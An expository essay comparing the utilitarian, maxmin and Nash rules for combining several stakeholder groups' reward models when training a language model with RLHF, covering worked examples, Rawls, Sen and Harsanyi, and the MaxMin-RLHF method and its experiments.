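# Combining several stakeholders' reward models: the worst-case rule compared with the utilitarian sum and Nash bargaining

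## One model, several stakeholders, several reward models

Companies build a language model in two stages. They first train it to predict text, then adjust it to give answers people like, using people's comparisons of alternative answers. When those people disagree, the second stage becomes a problem of collective choice, because one model answers everyone and an answer that suits one group of users may irritate or fail another.

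A developer can preserve the disagreement between groups by learning a separate reward model, or scoring function, for each one. Someone must then choose a rule for combining the scores, and three rules recur in the research. The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum of the groups' expected rewards. The maxmin rule, which many authors call the egalitarian rule, maximizes the lowest of them. The Nash rule, which comes from bargaining theory, maximizes the product of the groups' gains over what they would get without an agreement. All three rules are older than language models, and training the same model under each can produce different behavior.

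### How a model learns from comparisons

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano and colleagues proposed it in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues adapted it to language models in 2019, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as the standard pipeline, alongside newer methods that skip some of its steps.

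Developers begin with a reference model, which they have already fine-tuned on good example answers. They give it prompts, sample two responses to each, and ask a person which response is better. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, developers rely on such judgments because people can recognize acceptable behavior far more easily than they can specify it.

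The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these choices into numbers. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring $y$ to another response $y'$ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The log-odds of the preference equal the difference in reward, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change the predictions.

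Nobody observes the rewards themselves, so developers fit a reward model to the recorded choices. For each comparison, with $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the other, training charges the reward model a loss of

$$\log\Big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\Big)$$

and adjusts the model to make the total as small as possible. If the reward model already puts the preferred response three points ahead, the loss is about 0.05. If it puts that response three points behind, the loss is about 3.05. After enough comparisons the reward model can also score responses that no person has ever judged.

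In the last step the reward model takes the place of the human judge. Researchers call the language model a policy at this point, meaning a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts and the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (Halpern and colleagues write $\beta^{-1}$ where most papers write $\beta$, so in their notation a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.) The penalty is needed because reward models have errors, and without it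 the policy would end up producing the responses that the reward model overrates most.

If the policy can take any shape at all, the best one has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training reweights the responses the reference model could already produce. A two-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's odds against its rival by about 7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 55 when $\beta = 0.5$. Direct preference optimization, a newer method in the textbook, uses this formula to train the policy on the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model.

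### A reward model for each group

The standard pipeline assumes that a single reward function underlies everyone's choices. When two annotators disagree, it treats one of them as mistaken, and Halpern and colleagues point out that this makes annotators interchangeable. Assuming a single reward function is tolerable for judging which of two summaries contains more errors, but not for questions of tone, length, politics or religion, where people can still disagree however carefully they read.

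Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, drop the assumption and give each part of the population its own preference distribution. In their small-scale experiment, one group wants film reviews with positive sentiment and the other wants short ones. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, do much the same with "parties". A party is a persistent source of preferences across many prompts, and may be one individual or several people who all contribute comparisons to the same dataset. A stakeholder group, then, is the person or set of people that one reward model represents.

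On the statistical side little changes. Each comparison carries a label for the group it came from, and the Bradley-Terry formula holds within each group $i$ with that group's own reward function $r_i$. (Fitting one reward model to all the comparisons at once would also combine the groups, by a rule that nobody had openly chosen.) The real change comes at the policy step, because a policy no longer has one expected reward. It has one for each group:

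$$V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(x,y)\big], \qquad V(\pi) = \big(V_1(\pi), \dots, V_n(\pi)\big)$$

The list $V(\pi)$ is the policy's reward profile. Each entry is an average over all prompts, so a group that does badly on some prompts can still have a decent entry if it does well on others.

One policy is better than another if it gives some group more reward and no group less. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better in this sense. Usually many policies are Pareto optimal, and moving from one to another helps one group at another's expense. No amount of preference data can determine which of them to train. Zhong and colleagues distinguish the statistical task of learning the rewards from the normative task of choosing a rule for combining them. They also note that the list of groups and their weights come from outside the mathematics.

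### The three rules

The utilitarian rule chooses the policy with the highest sum of expected rewards:

$$\max_\pi \sum_i V_i(\pi)$$

A developer who wants larger groups to count for more can multiply each group's term by a weight, such as the group's share of the population.

Under the maxmin rule only the smallest entry of the profile counts:

$$\max_\pi \min_i V_i(\pi)$$

The Nash rule needs one more ingredient, the disagreement point $d = (d_1, \dots, d_n)$, which records the reward each group would get if no common policy were agreed. The rule multiplies the gains over it, and considers only policies that leave no group below its fallback:

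$$\max_\pi \prod_i \big(V_i(\pi) - d_i\big)$$

For language models, the reference model is a natural candidate for the fallback, since it is what everyone would have without preference training. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) makes a similar choice for prediction models, treating the groups as the bargainers and a baseline predictor as their fallback. Zhong and colleagues instead multiply the rewards themselves, after adding a constant that makes every reward positive. This constant serves as a disagreement point, and they note that a different constant may lead to a different policy.

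Bargaining theorists usually apply the maxmin rule to gains over the fallback too. For example, the egalitarian solution in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) maximizes the smallest gain over the fallback, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues maximize the smallest reward. The two versions agree whenever every group's fallback is zero. The fallback doesn't affect which policy the utilitarian rule chooses, because subtracting a fixed amount from each group's reward changes every policy's sum by the same amount.

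Zhong and colleagues also show how closely the three are related. For positive rewards, take the power mean

$$W_\alpha = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i V_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

The power mean with exponent $\alpha$ is the ordinary average when $\alpha = 1$, and it then ranks policies as the sum does. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them as the product does, and as $\alpha$ falls toward minus infinity it approaches the minimum. The three rules therefore differ only in the value of $\alpha$, and lowering it gives more influence to whoever has least. In training, the KL penalty stays whichever rule a developer picks. Chakraborty and colleagues, for instance, subtract it from the lowest group's expected reward.

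### A running example

Consider an example with one prompt, two stakeholder groups of equal size and three possible responses. Group 1 could be specialists who want full technical detail, and group 2 could be newcomers who want plain language. Rewards are measured in points above the reference model, so the reference model has the profile (0, 0), which is the disagreement point. The example leaves out the KL penalty.

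| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 10 | **21** | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

The utilitarian rule picks A, the Nash rule picks B and the maxmin rule picks C. All three responses are Pareto optimal and improve on the reference model for both groups, so none is an obviously bad choice. Power means rank A first for any $\alpha$ above about 0.73, C first for any $\alpha$ below about −1.63, and B first in between.

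Under the Bradley-Terry formula, members of group 1 would prefer A to B about 95% of the time. Members of group 2 would prefer B to A about 88% of the time and C to B about 73% of the time. Adding or comparing rewards across the two columns assumes that a point means the same for both groups, which the preference comparisons alone do not establish.

A policy may randomize over the three responses, but no mixture gives a higher expected sum than A or a higher lowest expected reward than C. Let $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ be the probabilities of the three responses. The expected sum is $11p_A + 10p_B + 8p_C$, which reaches its maximum of 11 only when A is certain. Group 2's expected reward is $p_A + 3p_B + 4p_C$, which never exceeds 4. The lowest expected reward therefore cannot exceed 4 either, and it reaches 4 only when C is certain.

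The product takes one extra step. For any mixture,

$$3V_1 + 7V_2 = 37p_A + 42p_B + 40p_C \le 42$$

Two positive numbers that add up to at most 42 have a product of at most $21 \times 21 = 441$. Applying this to $3V_1$ and $7V_2$ gives $3V_1 \times 7V_2 \le 441$, so $V_1 V_2 \le 21$. Only choosing B with certainty reaches that value, so mixing does not help. For example, a coin flip between A and C gives (7, 2.5), which is the same as B for group 1 but worse for group 2.

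Lotteries can matter in other cases. Suppose the only responses were worth (10, 1) and (1, 10). Either response leaves one group with 1, while a coin flip between them gives each group an expected 5.5. The maxmin and Nash rules would both choose the coin flip, and the utilitarian rule would be indifferent, since every mixture sums to 11.

### Two meanings of "worst case"

Machine learning researchers used the lowest of several reward scores for another purpose before they applied the idea to groups of people. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) addresses the danger that a policy will exploit a reward model's errors. It trains several reward models and gives the policy only the lowest of their scores, so the policy gains nothing by producing a bad response if even one model does not overrate it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported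 Regularization* (2025) writes this method as $\min_i R_i(x,y)$, which looks almost exactly like the maxmin rule.

In an ensemble, the index $i$ runs over different estimates of one reward function, and at most one of them can be exactly right. In the maxmin rule, $i$ runs over groups of people, and every reward model may be perfectly accurate about its own group. More data should bring an ensemble's estimates closer together, but it won't reduce the disagreement between specialists and newcomers, and may well show that they disagree more than anyone thought.

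The ensemble method also takes the minimum for each response separately, whereas the maxmin rule first averages over prompts and responses and then takes the minimum. With the (10, 1) and (1, 10) responses, the ensemble method would value every mixture at 1, so it would rate the coin flip no higher than either response alone.

A developer can guard against errors in the reward estimates while also balancing the groups' interests. Zhong and colleagues compute a range of plausible reward functions for each group, score each policy by the product of the groups' rewards under the least favorable functions in those ranges, and choose the policy with the highest score. This applies the Nash rule to cautious estimates, and they do the same with the utilitarian sum and the rule that favors the worst-served group. From here on, "worst case" refers to the worst-served group unless the text says otherwise.

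The word "Nash" is ambiguous too. Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues also survey, treats two policies as players in a game and trains toward the game's equilibrium. Each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to the other's. Unlike Nash bargaining, this method involves no bargaining among groups and no disagreement point.

### Why not a separate model for each person?

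The three rules conflict only because everyone has to share one policy. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) formalizes the alternative, in which each user $i$ gets a policy $\pi_i$ anchored to the same reference model. In the running example, group 1 would get response A and group 2 would get response C. The resulting profile of (10, 4) has a sum of 14 and a product of 40. Each group gets at least as much as it could from any shared policy, so the rules no longer conflict.

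Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should personalize models wherever they can. Training on everyone's preferences together aims at an "average user" who may not exist. Some people want a concise definition and others a worked example, and neither group is wrong about quality. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text generation, and notes that lightweight adapters have made it cheap to serve thousands of variants of one model. For style, tone, length and level of difficulty this seems right to me, because giving each person their own variant can satisfy everyone at least as well as any compromise on a shared model.

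Gârbacea acknowledges several limits to the argument. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the treatment of content that harms third parties must stay the same for every user, whatever that user prefers. Gârbacea would set those limits through open deliberation that people can contest. But people disagree about where the limits belong, so their views still have to be combined for the part of a model's behavior where most is at stake. The system also knows nothing about a new user. Gârbacea regards this "cold start" as an engineering problem, and better methods may well shorten it, but the model still has to answer the first message without knowing the user's preferences.

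That first answer comes from a default, which many people never change. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate responses to each contentious prompt. A model also ranked the responses using OpenAI's written rules for model behavior, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI doubts that one set of behaviors will ever suit everyone, so it invests in personalization, but it still sought public input because "the defaults of a model are powerful". It also wants a wide range of views to inform the limits on personalization, which are a policy that all users share.

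Sometimes a single response reaches several people, so it cannot be personalized for each of them. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built around one user but came to involve other people, for example in family conversations or when friends planned something together. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the same situation as one in which each user has a separate utility function and one action can help some users while harming others. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, are otherwise wary of collapsing many preferences into one, but they accept that aggregation is useful when a system must choose an action.

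OpenAI faced a version of this problem in a pilot that let several people talk to ChatGPT in one conversation. *Group chats in ChatGPT* says that the assistant did not draw on anyone's personal memory and that the group could give it one set of custom instructions. *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* says that OpenAI began winding the feature down on July 9, 2026, while it looks for other ways to make ChatGPT collaborative. In any such feature, a specialist and a newcomer reading the same reply cannot have both A and C, and they cannot reach the profile (10, 4).

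## The case for maximizing the lowest reward

When everyone has to share one policy, most groups get less than a model of their own would give them. Defenders of the maxmin rule hold that any improvement should go first to the group with the least. In the running example, the rule chooses C, which gives the specialists and the newcomers 4 points each, over A, which gives the specialists 10 and the newcomers 1. The specialists get six points less than under A, but they are still no worse off than the newcomers, and defenders of the rule consider that enough to justify the choice.

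The choice under the maxmin rule depends only on levels, meaning how much each stakeholder has, whereas under the utilitarian sum only the gains and losses matter, whoever receives them. Much of the philosophical argument is about whether a rule can reasonably ignore either kind of information.

### Rawls's difference principle

People often call the maxmin rule "Rawlsian", after the political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) argues that nobody earns their natural talents or family background, so income and opportunity should not simply follow them. His difference principle says that the better prospects of the fortunate are just only if they are part of a scheme that also improves the prospects of the least advantaged. High rewards for entrepreneurs meet this condition if they make the economy work well enough to raise the prospects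 of unskilled workers.

A developer could argue along the same lines about users. No group chose how many of its members would become annotators, or how well the reference model's behavior would suit it. A rule that lets these accidents determine how useful the model is to each group needs justification, and it is hardest to justify to the group that benefits least.

Still, the label fits loosely. The difference principle measures people's positions in primary goods, which are things like rights, opportunities and income that anyone would want whatever else they wanted, whereas a reward model measures how much a group likes a response. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, notes that people often attribute to Rawls the rule of judging a society by the utility of its worst-off member, but that Rawls himself does not. The difference principle also applies to the basic institutions of a society,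 and only after equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity are in place. The maxmin rule has no such prior requirements unless a developer adds them.

Rawls even avoids the name "maximin" for the difference principle, because economists use it for a rule of choice under uncertainty. Under that rule, someone who doesn't know which circumstances will hold picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls thinks this makes sense only in unusual situations, where people cannot estimate the probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and face alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept. A developer deciding how long film reviews should be meets none of these conditions, though one whose model talks to people in a mental health crisis may well meet the last.

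This weakens the case for the maxmin rule less than it might seem to. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls the equity criterion and the rule for uncertain choices "two very different things" and defends the first without relying on the second. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, discusses a later defence based on reciprocity. In a passage Otsuka quotes, Rawls requires a fair agreement to remove the bargaining advantages that accumulate over a society's history, and denies that people should receive shares according to their "threat advantage". This objection applies to the Nash rule, because a group with a better fallback can secure more. It also applies to a maxmin rule that counts gains over the fallback, but not to one applied to the rewards themselves.

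### Sen and leximin

The economist Amartya Sen did much to formalize the egalitarian rule. In his 1979 lecture, he asks how to divide income between two people, one of whom is disabled and gets half as much utility as the other from any given income. Maximizing the utilitarian sum can then leave the disabled person with less income, even though they already get less utility from each unit of it.

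Suppose there are 100 units of income to divide, and an income of $x$ is worth $\sqrt{x}$ to the disabled person and $2\sqrt{x}$ to the other. The sum is highest when the disabled person gets 20 units and the other gets 80, for utilities of about 4.5 and 17.9. The maxmin rule reverses the shares, which gives both people a utility of about 8.9. Total utility drops from about 22.4 to 17.9.

Reward models can produce a similar pattern. The Bradley-Terry formula gives smaller reward differences to a group whose members choose less consistently, so the sum gives that group less influence over the policy. Comparisons alone are not enough to determine whether smaller reward differences mean that the group has less at stake.

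Sen does not advocate the maxmin rule, and argues in the same lecture that the utilitarian, total-utility and Rawlsian conceptions of equality all have serious limitations. One defect of maxmin is easy to repair. If one response is worth (4, 4) to groups 1 and 2 and another is worth (9, 4), maxmin ranks them equally, although the second is better for group 1 and no worse for group 2. Sen's *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976) notes that maxmin can therefore violate the Pareto principle, while its lexicographic version, leximin, cannot. Leximin compares the worst-off first and, if they tie, the second worst-off, and so on, so here it selects (9, 4). Rawls also states this version but expects to need it rarely, because when the better-off have a lot to gain there will usually be a way to help the worst-off as well.

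Sen's defence of leximin centres on an equity axiom for two people. If one person is worse off than the other under both of two options, and they disagree about which option is better, the one the worse-off person prefers must rank at least as high. Newcomers are worse off than specialists under both A and B, and newcomers prefer B, so B ranks at least as high as A. Sen finds the reasoning for leximin most persuasive with two people, and thinks its least acceptable feature comes from extending it to many. With a hundred groups, a small gain to the worst-off group can outweigh losses to all the other ninety-nine.

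### Harsanyi's objection

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, by the economist Harsanyi (1975), is a long attack on Rawls that centres on that feature. In one of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the doctor must treat the patient with cancer, who is less fortunate. In another example, a treatment would very slightly help one severely disabled person but cost so much that many gifted students would have to go without higher education. The principle requires the treatment however many students lose out and however much they lose.

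Similar cases can be constructed for reward models. Suppose one response gives groups 1 and 2 rewards of 4 each, and another gives them 100 and 3.9. Maxmin and leximin both choose the first, which gives group 1 96 points less than the second would and group 2 only 0.1 more.

Rawls anticipated a version of this objection, conceding that it seems extraordinary for the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. Rawls replies that such choices do not come up. In a society that already guarantees liberty and fair opportunity, the better-off gain through training, investment and organization that also benefit others, so nobody can move advantages around in arbitrary combinations. This reply carries over badly to language models, because a policy's probability can move from one response to another in any proportion, and nothing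 in training makes the specialists' gains also benefit the newcomers. Rawls also distinguishes designing institutions from dividing a fixed stock among people with known desires, and says that thinking about justice in the second way leads, in its general form, to utilitarianism. Choosing a policy for groups whose reward models are already known looks uncomfortably like dividing a fixed stock.

After reading the criticism, Rawls added that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for institutions and not for a doctor's decisions about patients. Harsanyi quotes this in a postscript and rejects it. The doctor's decision becomes a large-scale one when a health system must choose whether to favour the sickest patients or those who would benefit most, and Harsanyi asks how many people must be involved before different moral principles apply. A defender of maximin could answer that the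 principle depends on the kind of decision rather than the number of people, since a default model serving millions resembles an institution more than a single doctor. Even so, the model's possible responses could still include the one with rewards (100, 3.9).

Defenders of leximin can also argue that the objection is meaningless. Claiming that one person loses a lot while another gains a little requires comparing the sizes of gains and losses between people. Sen points out that if only levels can be compared (who is better off than whom), the objection cannot be stated, but if gains and losses are comparable too, defenders have to answer it. Leximin needs comparable levels, and preference comparisons don't provide them. The Bradley-Terry formula determines differences in reward within a group but not the group's level, since adding a constant to all of a group's rewards changes no prediction.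 A developer has to establish those levels by some other means to identify which group's reward is lowest.

The objection shows that absolute priority for the lowest group can impose large losses on other groups, but not that the utilitarian sum is the right alternative, because a rule can give the worst-off extra weight without giving them absolute priority. Harsanyi concedes that the two theories would give much the same recommendations in most everyday situations. He also accepts maximin as an approximation in areas such as optimal taxation theory, where it has the advantage of needing few detailed comparisons between people. *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) traces the disagreement to different moral ideals rather than a technical mistake on either side. Rawls wants terms that respect each person's autonomy and that people can offer one another reciprocally, whereas Harsanyi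 wants an impersonal judgment that adds up everyone's utility.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

Chakraborty and colleagues turned the egalitarian rule into a training method. It needs a dataset that records which annotator made each comparison. The developer has to set the number of groups in advance but does not need to know who belongs to which group.

The first stage sorts the annotators into groups and fits a reward model for each, using a form of expectation-maximization, a standard technique for data with hidden categories. It starts with one reward model per group and alternates two steps:

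1. For every annotator, it calculates how probable each reward model makes that person's recorded choices, and it puts the person in the group whose model gives the highest probability.
2. It retrains each reward model on the comparisons of the people who are now in its group.

For annotator $h$ and group $u$, the probability in the first step is a product over all of that person's comparisons:

$$\prod_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\ \text{from}\ h} \sigma\big(r_u(x,y^+) - r_u(x,y^-)\big)$$

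Suppose an annotator has made two choices. If one model assigns those choices probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 and another assigns them 0.3 and 0.4, the products are 0.56 and 0.12, so the annotator joins the first model's group. The two steps repeat until they converge. Each annotator belongs to exactly one group at a time.

The second stage trains the policy. In each round, the method estimates each group's expected reward under the current policy and finds the group with the lowest. It then updates the policy once using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with that group's reward minus the KL penalty as the objective. If the update raises the newcomers' expected reward above the specialists', the next update uses the specialists' reward model. The lowest group can change many times during training.

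*MPO* (2025), which proposes a less compute-intensive way of mixing preferences after training, lists the drawbacks of this approach. Balancing conflicting objectives makes training unstable, and a developer has to train several reward models as well as run the reinforcement learning. The rule also optimizes for whichever group appears to have the lowest reward, so a badly learned reward model for a small group can steer the policy for everyone.

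*Projection Optimization* (2025) reaches nearly the same goal with a different method. It sets a target for the groups' combined reward and trains the policy to come as close to it as possible. An exponent determines how the rewards are combined, as in the power mean. When the exponent is minus infinity, the target becomes a minimum level that every group must reach. If the developer sets this level close to the best achievable maxmin value, the policy's maxmin value is also close to the best.

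### Maxmin as a weighted sum

The maxmin policy is also the best policy for a certain weighted sum of the rewards. The proof is short and gives the policy's exact form.

Let $w = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$ be a list of non-negative weights that add up to 1. A weighted average of the groups' rewards can never be lower than the lowest of them, and it equals the lowest when that group has all the weight. So

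$$\min_i V_i(\pi) = \min_w \sum_i w_i V_i(\pi)$$

and a developer who applies the maxmin rule with a KL penalty is solving

$$\max_\pi \min_w \Big[\sum_i w_i V_i(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

One can picture this as a game in which the developer picks a policy and an opponent then picks the weights that make it look worst. The expression in brackets is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, and with finitely many prompts and responses both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets. Under those conditions the minimax theorem says that the order of play makes no difference:

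$$\max_\pi \min_w [\dots] = \min_w \max_\pi [\dots]$$

On the right-hand side the opponent moves first, so the developer faces fixed weights and therefore a single combined reward, $\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)$. This is the ordinary RLHF problem, whose solution reweights the reference model's responses, a form that *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) calls the softmax policy. With $w^*$ for the weights that are least favourable to the developer, the maxmin policy is

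$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i^*\, r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

To find $w^*$, substitute the best policy for each $w$ back into the objective. Its value is then

$$G(w) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

which is a convex function of the weights, and $w^*$ minimizes it. The slope of $G$ with respect to $w_i$ is group $i$'s expected reward under the policy for those weights. If a group with positive weight had more reward than some other group, moving weight to the other group would make $G$ smaller. At the minimum, then, every group with positive weight has the same expected reward, which is the lowest in the profile, and any group above that level has a weight of zero.

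Suppose there are two responses, worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) to groups 1 and 2, and the reference model gives the first 80% of the time. Equal weights leave the model unchanged, with expected rewards of (0.8, 0.2). With $\beta = 0.5$, the least favourable weights are about 0.15 for group 1 and 0.85 for group 2, and the resulting policy gives each response half the time, so the expected rewards are (0.5, 0.5). With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is too strong for the weights to equalize the rewards. Group 2 gets all the weight, but the expected rewards are still about (0.6, 0.4).

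In the running example, which has no penalty, any weight on the specialists between 0 and 0.25 is least favourable. With three quarters of the weight on the newcomers, A scores 3.25 and B and C tie at 4, even though B's lowest reward is smaller than C's. Without a penalty, the maxmin policy is always among the best for the least favourable weights, but other policies may tie with it; adding the penalty makes the best policy unique.

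One of Harsanyi's complaints about maximin is that it amounts to assigning a probability of one, or nearly one, to being the worst-off person. This is right about how the rule scores a fixed policy, since all the weight goes to the lowest group. But the policy that wins often corresponds to much less extreme weights, such as the 0.15 and 0.85 above. Those weights come from the available responses, the penalty and the reference model, and they don't reflect anyone's view of how much each group should matter. A utilitarian who favours certain groups chooses the weights beforehand and can be asked to defend them.

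The same result implies that if repeated updates for the lowest group settle down, each group's share of the updates roughly matches its weight in $w^*$. Group Robust Preference Optimization, a related method, adjusts group weights in a similar way without fitting separate reward models. The result also implies that a group above the lowest level has no influence on the final policy. If two responses are worth (4, 4) and (9, 4) to groups 1 and 2, group 2 has all the weight and is indifferent, so the policy keeps the reference model's proportions of the two responses. MaxMin-RLHF has no leximin step that would shift the policy toward (9, 4).

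### What the experiments found

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small, old language model, using IMDb film reviews and artificial preferences. The majority, which supplied 80% of the data, preferred whichever text a sentiment classifier rated more positive, and the minority preferred the shorter text. Training on a single pooled reward model produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

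This test contains little conflict between the groups. The majority was nearly indifferent to length, and the minority was nearly indifferent to sentiment, so a short positive review satisfies both. The pooled model missed this solution, but a sensible weighted sum might have found it as well as maxmin did.

The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from written descriptions of what each group liked. They covered three pairs of opposed groups, labelled P1 to P3. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. When the two groups in a pair were equally large, the clustering put every user in the right group after the fourth round.

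The researchers then varied the ratio of majority to minority users in the P1 data and measured how often a single pooled reward model predicted each group's choices:

| Majority : minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

At 10:1, the pooled model scored below 0.5 for the minority, which is worse than random guessing and means that it more often than not gave the higher reward to the response a minority user had rejected. Most of the drop had already happened at 2:1, so a group does not have to be tiny to be poorly served.

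The reported total is the unweighted average of the two groups' accuracies. Weighting by group size gives about 0.69 at both 1:1 and 10:1. A developer who checked only the accuracy on the whole population would have seen no sign that the model was failing the minority. This is a strong practical reason to measure each group separately, whichever rule one prefers.

The last test compared full policies by having GPT-4 judge how often each trained model's answer beat the original Tulu2-7B's on 50 prompts. In each pair, group A is the majority when the data are unbalanced. All figures are percentages.

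| Training | P1A | P1B | P2A | P2B | P3A | P3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

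MaxMin-RLHF did 10 to 15 points better for the minority than the pooled models trained at 10:1 in all three pairs. Its lead over the pooled models trained on balanced data was 2 to 8 points for the same groups. With 50 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. The results on unbalanced data are harder to dismiss as chance, because every minority group liked the pooled model's answers less than those of the model it started from, at both 6:1 and 10:1.

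Every baseline in the table is a pooled reward model. None of them adds up the two separately learned reward models or multiplies them in a Nash product, so the experiment changes both how the rewards are learned and how they are combined. Chakraborty and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, pooling averages the groups' choice probabilities. This is different from the utilitarian sum and can reverse the sum's ranking.

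Suppose 80% of people rate response A one point above response B, and the remaining 20% rate it five points below. The first group prefers A 73% of the time, and the second less than 1% of the time. Overall, A wins about 59% of comparisons, so the pooled reward model puts it ahead by about 0.35 points. The population-weighted sum of rewards is $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 5 = -0.2$, which puts A behind. In this case, the sum protects the minority, unlike pooling. The experiments are good evidence for learning separate reward models, but they don't show whether to combine them by maxmin. Adding an equally weighted sum of the two learned models to the table would have helped a lot to answer that question.

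### What the impossibility theorem measures

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result for training with a single reward model. They define the alignment gap of a policy for group $u$ as the difference between what the group would get from its own best policy $\pi_u^*$ and what it gets from the policy in question, with the KL penalty included in both. Writing $F_u(\pi)$ for group $u$'s expected reward minus the penalty,

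$$\mathrm{Gap}_u(\pi) = F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi)$$

The proof begins with the reward models. Suppose that rewards are linear in some features of the text whose size is at most $D$, and that group $u$ makes up a share $\eta_u$ of the data. With two groups, the parameters of the pooled reward model differ from those of group $u$'s own by at least

$$\frac{\mathrm{TV}(p_1, p_2)\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

where $\mathrm{TV}(p_1, p_2)$ is the total variation distance, a measure of how far apart the two groups' preference probabilities are. The theorem then converts this mismatch into a minimum alignment gap. The minimum rises as a group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

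With an 80/20 split, the bound on the mismatch is four times as large for the minority as for the majority. It is above zero for both groups, so by this standard a pooled model fails both. With a KL penalty, each group has exactly one best policy. If those two policies differ, any shared policy leaves a gap for at least one group, whether the developer uses pooling, the sum, the Nash product or maxmin. The theorem therefore shows that people who want different things cannot all have their favourite model. This favours personalization but gives no reason to prefer maxmin to another way of sharing a model.

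Judging fairness by the alignment gap would count against maxmin in the running example, because the maxmin rule addresses only whether a group has less than others, not how far it falls short of its own best. The specialists' best response is worth 10 to them and the newcomers' best is worth 4. Response A therefore leaves gaps of 0 and 3, B leaves 3 and 1, and C, the maxmin choice, leaves 6 and 0, which includes the largest single gap of the three. A developer who wanted to make the largest gap as small as possible would give A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, for a profile of (8.2, 2.2) and a gap of 1.8 for each group.

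### Where the minimum is taken

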